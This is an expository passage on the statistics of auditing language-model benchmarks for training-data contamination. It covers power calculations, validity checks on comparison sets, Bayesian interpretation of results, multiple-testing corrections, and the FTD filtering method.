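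Suppose a share α of a benchmark's items was in the training data, and a detector gives every item a score. The scores of clean items follow a distribution P₀ and those of exposed items follow P₁. The scores of randomly chosen items then follow the mixture

Q = (1 − α) × P₀ + α × P₁

If α is 10%, nine out of ten scores come from the same distribution as on a clean benchmark. Shihab and colleagues show that the chance of detecting the rest depends on

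α × ρ × √m

Here m is the number of items and ρ measures how far P₁ is from P₀. Its square is the average of (P₁/P₀ − 1)² over clean items. If exposure doesn't change anything the auditor can observe, ρ is zero and adding items doesn't help. Because of the square root, detecting a share half as large takes four times as many items.

An auditor who uses one particular score can replace ρ with that score's efficacy e, which is never larger than ρ. The efficacy is the difference between the average scores of exposed and clean items, divided by the standard deviation among clean items. The number of items needed is then

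m ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (α × e))²

The first number, 1.645, sets the cut-off that a clean benchmark exceeds 5% of the time. The second, 0.842, is the extra distance needed for a contaminated benchmark to exceed the cut-off 80% of the time.

An efficacy of 0.2 means that exposed items score, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation higher than clean ones. If the scores are normally distributed, this gives an AUROC of about 0.56. An efficacy of 0.2 is realistic for light exposure. By the same conversion, the three scores tried on MMLU questions that appeared once in the larger Hubble model's training data had efficacies of 0.08 to 0.29.

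The table solves the formula for the smallest share that an audit can detect with 80% power.

| Benchmark | Items | Efficacy 0.1 | Efficacy 0.2 | Efficacy 0.5 | Efficacy 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's AIME | 30 | None | None | 91% | 45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | None | 56% | 22% | 11% |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 68% | 34% | 14% | 7% |
| MATH test set | 5,000 | 35% | 18% | 7% | 4% |

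At an efficacy of 0.2, about 450 of the GSM8K questions would have to be in the training data for an audit to detect contamination. An audit could not detect even full exposure of the AIME, because that would take 155 problems, more than the AIME has.

These figures assume the auditor knows the average clean score exactly. An auditor who estimates it from n₀ comparison items must replace m with 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀). With 1,319 comparison questions for GSM8K, the smallest detectable share rises from 34% to 48%.

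### Where the formula is too optimistic

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on 12 combinations of a small model and a text collection. For each, they split 1,400 texts at random and trained the model further on one half. They used the formula to calculate how many items an audit would need to detect a 20% share with 80% power.

In all nine combinations that passed the validity checks, the formula prescribed too few items. It prescribed 14 to 72, but the power at those sizes was only 1% to 74%. In the eight cases where the number actually needed could be estimated, the formula typically prescribed about 60% of it.

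The efficacy estimates were not the main problem, since they changed little between samples in an earlier run of the same design. The researchers suspect that the normal approximation behind the formula fails with a few dozen items and that their permutation test was stricter than its nominal 5%, but they did not separate the two causes. In three other runs, the formula prescribed 208 to 371 items, which was compatible with the measured power. The approximation may therefore be more accurate for a benchmark the size of GSM8K, but the shares in the table are best cases.

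Their remedy is to simulate the audit. The auditor takes the scores of items known to be exposed or clean, draws many artificial benchmarks with a 20% exposed share, and runs the planned test on each. The auditor then raises the number of items until enough simulated audits detect the exposure, and confirms the number on separate items. This gave 30 to 120 items for eight of the nine combinations, with a power of 79% to 92%. For the ninth, the simulation found no adequate number, and the 22 items prescribed by the formula gave a power of 1%.

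Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the exposed share. The limit holds with 95% confidence, whatever the score distributions look like. It is zero unless the audited items' average score exceeds the clean average by more than an allowance for chance.

That allowance is too large for an audit of realistic size. It is about 0.17 with 512 audited items, 250 clean items and scores between 0 and 1. In the six settings tested, exposed and clean averages differed by 0.11 to 0.26, so if 20% of the audited items were exposed, the audited average would rise by at most 0.05. That is less than the allowance, and the limit was zero every time. Certifying an exposed share of 10% to 20% would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group, so a limit of zero from a smaller audit is not evidence that a benchmark is clean.

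### Checks on the comparison

These calculations are meaningful only if the known clean items behave like clean benchmark items, so Shihab and colleagues include four checks in the audit.

| Check | What must hold | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Blind separation | A text-only classifier cannot separate the two sets | A positive result may come from the content of the texts |
| Stable clean scores | Clean items score about the same in models with and without the exposure | The clean items are no longer a valid baseline |
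| Stable score distributions | P₀ and P₁ stay the same as the exposed share changes | Power measured at one share does not apply to another |
| Independent items | Near-duplicates, paraphrases and repeated answers to one item count once | The audit has less power than its item count suggests |

The first six settings failed the blind check badly because the exposed and clean texts came from different collections. A classifier that saw only the text separated them with an AUROC of about 0.95. Calculations based on efficacy still predicted the test's power well (R² of 0.83 to 0.98), but this was mostly power to tell the two collections apart.

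An auditor should also run the complete test on sets known to be clean, because an audit can pass the blind check and still flag too many clean sets. Shihab and colleagues trained two Pythia models on half of a sample from the reading benchmark SQuAD. The blind AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.49, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the contamination test flagged 29% and 57% of clean sets instead of 5%. The researchers excluded both models from the main analysis.

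The thresholds may be too lenient for weak signals. In the main experiment, the blind check allowed an AUROC of up to 0.55, which corresponds to a shift of 0.18 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. That shift is small compared with the efficacies of 1.7 to 3.5 in the nine valid combinations, but at an efficacy of 0.2 it is nearly as large as the effect of exposing every item. A shift also causes false positives more often as the sample grows. With 1,319 items on each side, a shift of 0.18 standard deviations in the scores would almost always cause a false positive.

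The independence check can change a result just as much. If 1,000 questions are about 100 passages, Shihab and colleagues would count them as 100 items. At an efficacy of 0.2, the smallest detectable share of exposed items would be 39% with 1,000 independent items, but with only 100, even full exposure could not be detected reliably.

Outside auditors of closed models usually have no items they know were in the training data, so they cannot measure efficacy. They can still assume several efficacies and report which shares would be detectable at each, as in the first table.

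### From error rates to belief

A test's power is the probability that it flags a contaminated model, and its false positive rate is the probability that it flags a clean one. A reader wants to know the probability that a model is contaminated given the test result. Calculating this with Bayes' rule also requires a prior, the probability of contamination the reader assigned before seeing the result.

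Suppose the prior is 20%, the power is 60% and the false positive rate is 10%. The table shows the expected results of 100 such audits. The last column shows the clean cases if the false positive rate were 50% instead, as a distribution shift might cause.

| Result | 20 contaminated cases | 80 clean cases, 10% false positives | 80 clean cases, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12 | 8 | 40 |
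| Negative | 8 | 72 | 40 |

With a good comparison set, 12 of the 20 positives are correct, so a positive result raises the probability of contamination from 20% to 60%. Under the shift, 12 of the 52 positives are correct, so a positive result raises the probability only to 23%. A negative result lowers it to 10% with the good comparison set (8 of 80 negatives are wrong) and to 17% under the shift (8 of 48).

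Readers with other priors can use the odds form of the rule, in which a positive result multiplies the odds of contamination by the ratio of power to the false positive rate. This ratio is 6 in the first case, so a 5% prior rises to 24% and a 50% prior rises to 86%. Overall accuracy, such as the 201 correct results out of 335 in Zarzecki and colleagues' study, cannot replace these two rates because it combines them into one number.

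If there is a 10% chance that the comparison set is so badly matched that even clean data would give a tiny p-value, the false positive rate is at least 10%, however small the p-value. A positive result could then raise a 20% prior probability of contamination to at most 71%, even if the test had perfect power.

Negative results need similar care because "contaminated" covers many levels of exposure. For the GSM8K audit with an efficacy of 0.2, a 5% false positive rate and a known clean average, the formula gives a power of about 98% if half of the questions were in the training data (heavy exposure), but only 18% if a tenth were (light exposure). If a reader initially gives each of these possibilities a 10% chance and a clean benchmark 80%, a negative result lowers the chance of heavy exposure to 0.3%, but the chance of light exposure only to 9.7%.

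The probability that exposure noticeably inflated a score is the probability of exposure multiplied by the probability that such exposure raises the score noticeably. If the probability of exposure is 60%, and the reader thinks that half of such exposures raise the score noticeably, the probability of noticeable inflation from this cause is 30%. The second estimate has to come from evidence about how exposure affects scores, including the effects of the number of copies, their timing and the answer format.

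### Naming individual items

The prior matters even more when an auditor accuses a model of having trained on particular texts. Banaei and colleagues measured this in their rerun of OLMo 2 training, using the original run as the reference model. With false positives held to 1%, their main score detected 3.8% of the documents they had inserted once. The share of flagged documents that were really in the training data depended on how many candidates were:

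- 0.8% if 0.2% of the candidates were in the training data
- 17% if 5% were
- 79% if half were

Repetition helped the test, which detected 79% of papers inserted eight times. But if 0.2% of the candidates were in the training data, only 13% of the papers the test flagged would have been in it.

### Many models and benchmarks at once

An auditor who tests ten models on ten benchmarks runs 100 tests. If there is no contamination and the significance cut-off is 5%, about five tests will be positive by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is above 99%. A paper that reported only the positive results would appear to show contamination.

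The simplest correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 100 tests, each p-value must then be at most 0.0005. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but it greatly reduces the tests' power. A shuffling test would also need at least 1,999 shuffles to produce such a small p-value.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the flagged cases.

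1. The auditor chooses a target rate q and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. The auditor finds the largest rank r for which the p-value is at most q × r / m.
3. The auditor flags that case and every case with a smaller p-value.

Suppose an auditor tests ten models with a target of 10%. The four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.024 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.2. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the auditor flags three models. An uncorrected cut-off of 0.05 would flag four, and a cut-off of 0.01 (10% divided by ten) would flag two.

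Niu and colleagues use this procedure to choose documents from a collection, with "not trained on" as the hypothesis to reject. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. In both cases, the guarantee limits false claims that a document was trained on.

The guarantee depends on valid p-values. Niu and colleagues prove that if the joint distribution of scores departs from their exchangeability assumption by at most δ, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event, the limit on the false discovery rate rises by at most δ. With a target of 10% and a δ of 0.15, up to 25% of the flagged documents could be false positives on average. In an experiment with medical questions and answers, making long answers more common in the comparison set pushed the false discovery rate above its 10% target when few of the tested records were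 in the training data.

Procedures that limit false positives can also flag very few documents. Niu and colleagues tested collections of research papers on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with half of each collection in its training data. Their test of the whole collection detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. But the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among flagged papers, identified fewer than 10% of the individual papers in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues applied the same procedure to their main score with a 5% target, it flagged none of the inserted documents, even when they made up half of the candidates.

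### FTD and the items that remain

For someone who wants to rescue a contaminated benchmark by keeping its clean items, the main error is to keep a contaminated one. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this purpose called FTD, which reverses the usual hypothesis and treats every item as contaminated until the evidence suggests otherwise.

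1. Several detectors, such as perplexity and Min-K% Prob, score each item. Comparing these scores with those of known contaminated items gives one p-value per detector, and a small p-value suggests that the item is clean.
2. Detectors that declare more items clean under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure get larger weights w.
3. A weighted sum, T = Σ w × tan((0.5 − p) × π), combines an item's p-values. The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T) / π.
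4. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses which items to keep.

Very small p-values influence the sum most. For example, two equally weighted detectors with p-values of 0.01 and 0.40 give a combined p-value of about 0.02.

FTD guarantees that the expected share of contaminated items among those it keeps stays below a chosen target, but only if the known contaminated items have the same score distribution as the contaminated items in the benchmark. If the model saw the known items many times and the benchmark items only once, the benchmark items would look clean by comparison and FTD could keep too many of them. The proof also relies on the weights converging to fixed values as the number of items grows, so the guarantee is less reliable for a small benchmark.

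Zhang and colleagues set a target of 15% contamination among the items FTD kept, and found 8.3% to 10.1% across three models and three datasets. For single detectors with ordinary cut-offs, the figure was as high as 29.2%. However, all three datasets, including WikiMIA, separate seen from unseen texts by date. The known contaminated items also came from the same datasets, which an outside auditor could rarely arrange.

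In a second experiment, closer to the intended use, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for ten passes on part of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The original model had ranked seventh of eight. Training on 5% of the questions moved it to fifth, and training on 25% moved it to second. After FTD filtered the questions, it ranked seventh again in both cases. With each of the six other detectors, it ranked fifth in the 5% case and fourth in the 25% case.

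The 5% case also shows that meeting a loose target does not ensure a correct ranking. A filter that removed nothing would leave 5% of the items contaminated, well within a 15% target, and the ranking would still be wrong. FTD did better because it reduced the share to 1.6%, which the guarantee did not require.

### What an audit report needs to state

Shihab and colleagues argue that a negative result is interpretable only together with the efficacy, the number of items and the outcome of the validity checks. Positive results need much of the same information. A reader who wants to apply Bayes' rule needs to know:

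- **The claim:** whether the audit tested exposure of single items, exposure of a dataset or inflation of a score, and for which version of the model.
- **The items:** how many independent items the audit used, and how the auditor grouped near-duplicates and questions with a shared source.
- **The comparison set:** where it came from, why the model could not have seen it, and how well a blind classifier separated it from the benchmark, with a confidence interval.
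- **The false positive rate:** how many known clean sets the complete test flagged, out of how many, and how closely those sets resembled the benchmark.
- **The power:** the smallest exposed share the test would usually detect, with the measured or assumed efficacy behind it.
- **The search:** every model, benchmark, detector and setting the auditor tried, including those that gave no detection, and any correction for multiple tests.

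An auditor might report that a contamination test found no significant difference between GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and 1,319 new ones, and that a blind classifier had an AUROC of 0.50 (0.48 to 0.52). The auditor would also report that the contamination test had flagged 9 of 200 known clean sets and that, at an assumed efficacy of 0.2, it had 80% power only if at least 48% of the questions were in the training data. A reader could then largely dismiss the possibility that the model had trained on the whole test set with an efficacy of at least 0.2, but not the possibility that it had seen a hundred of the questions.
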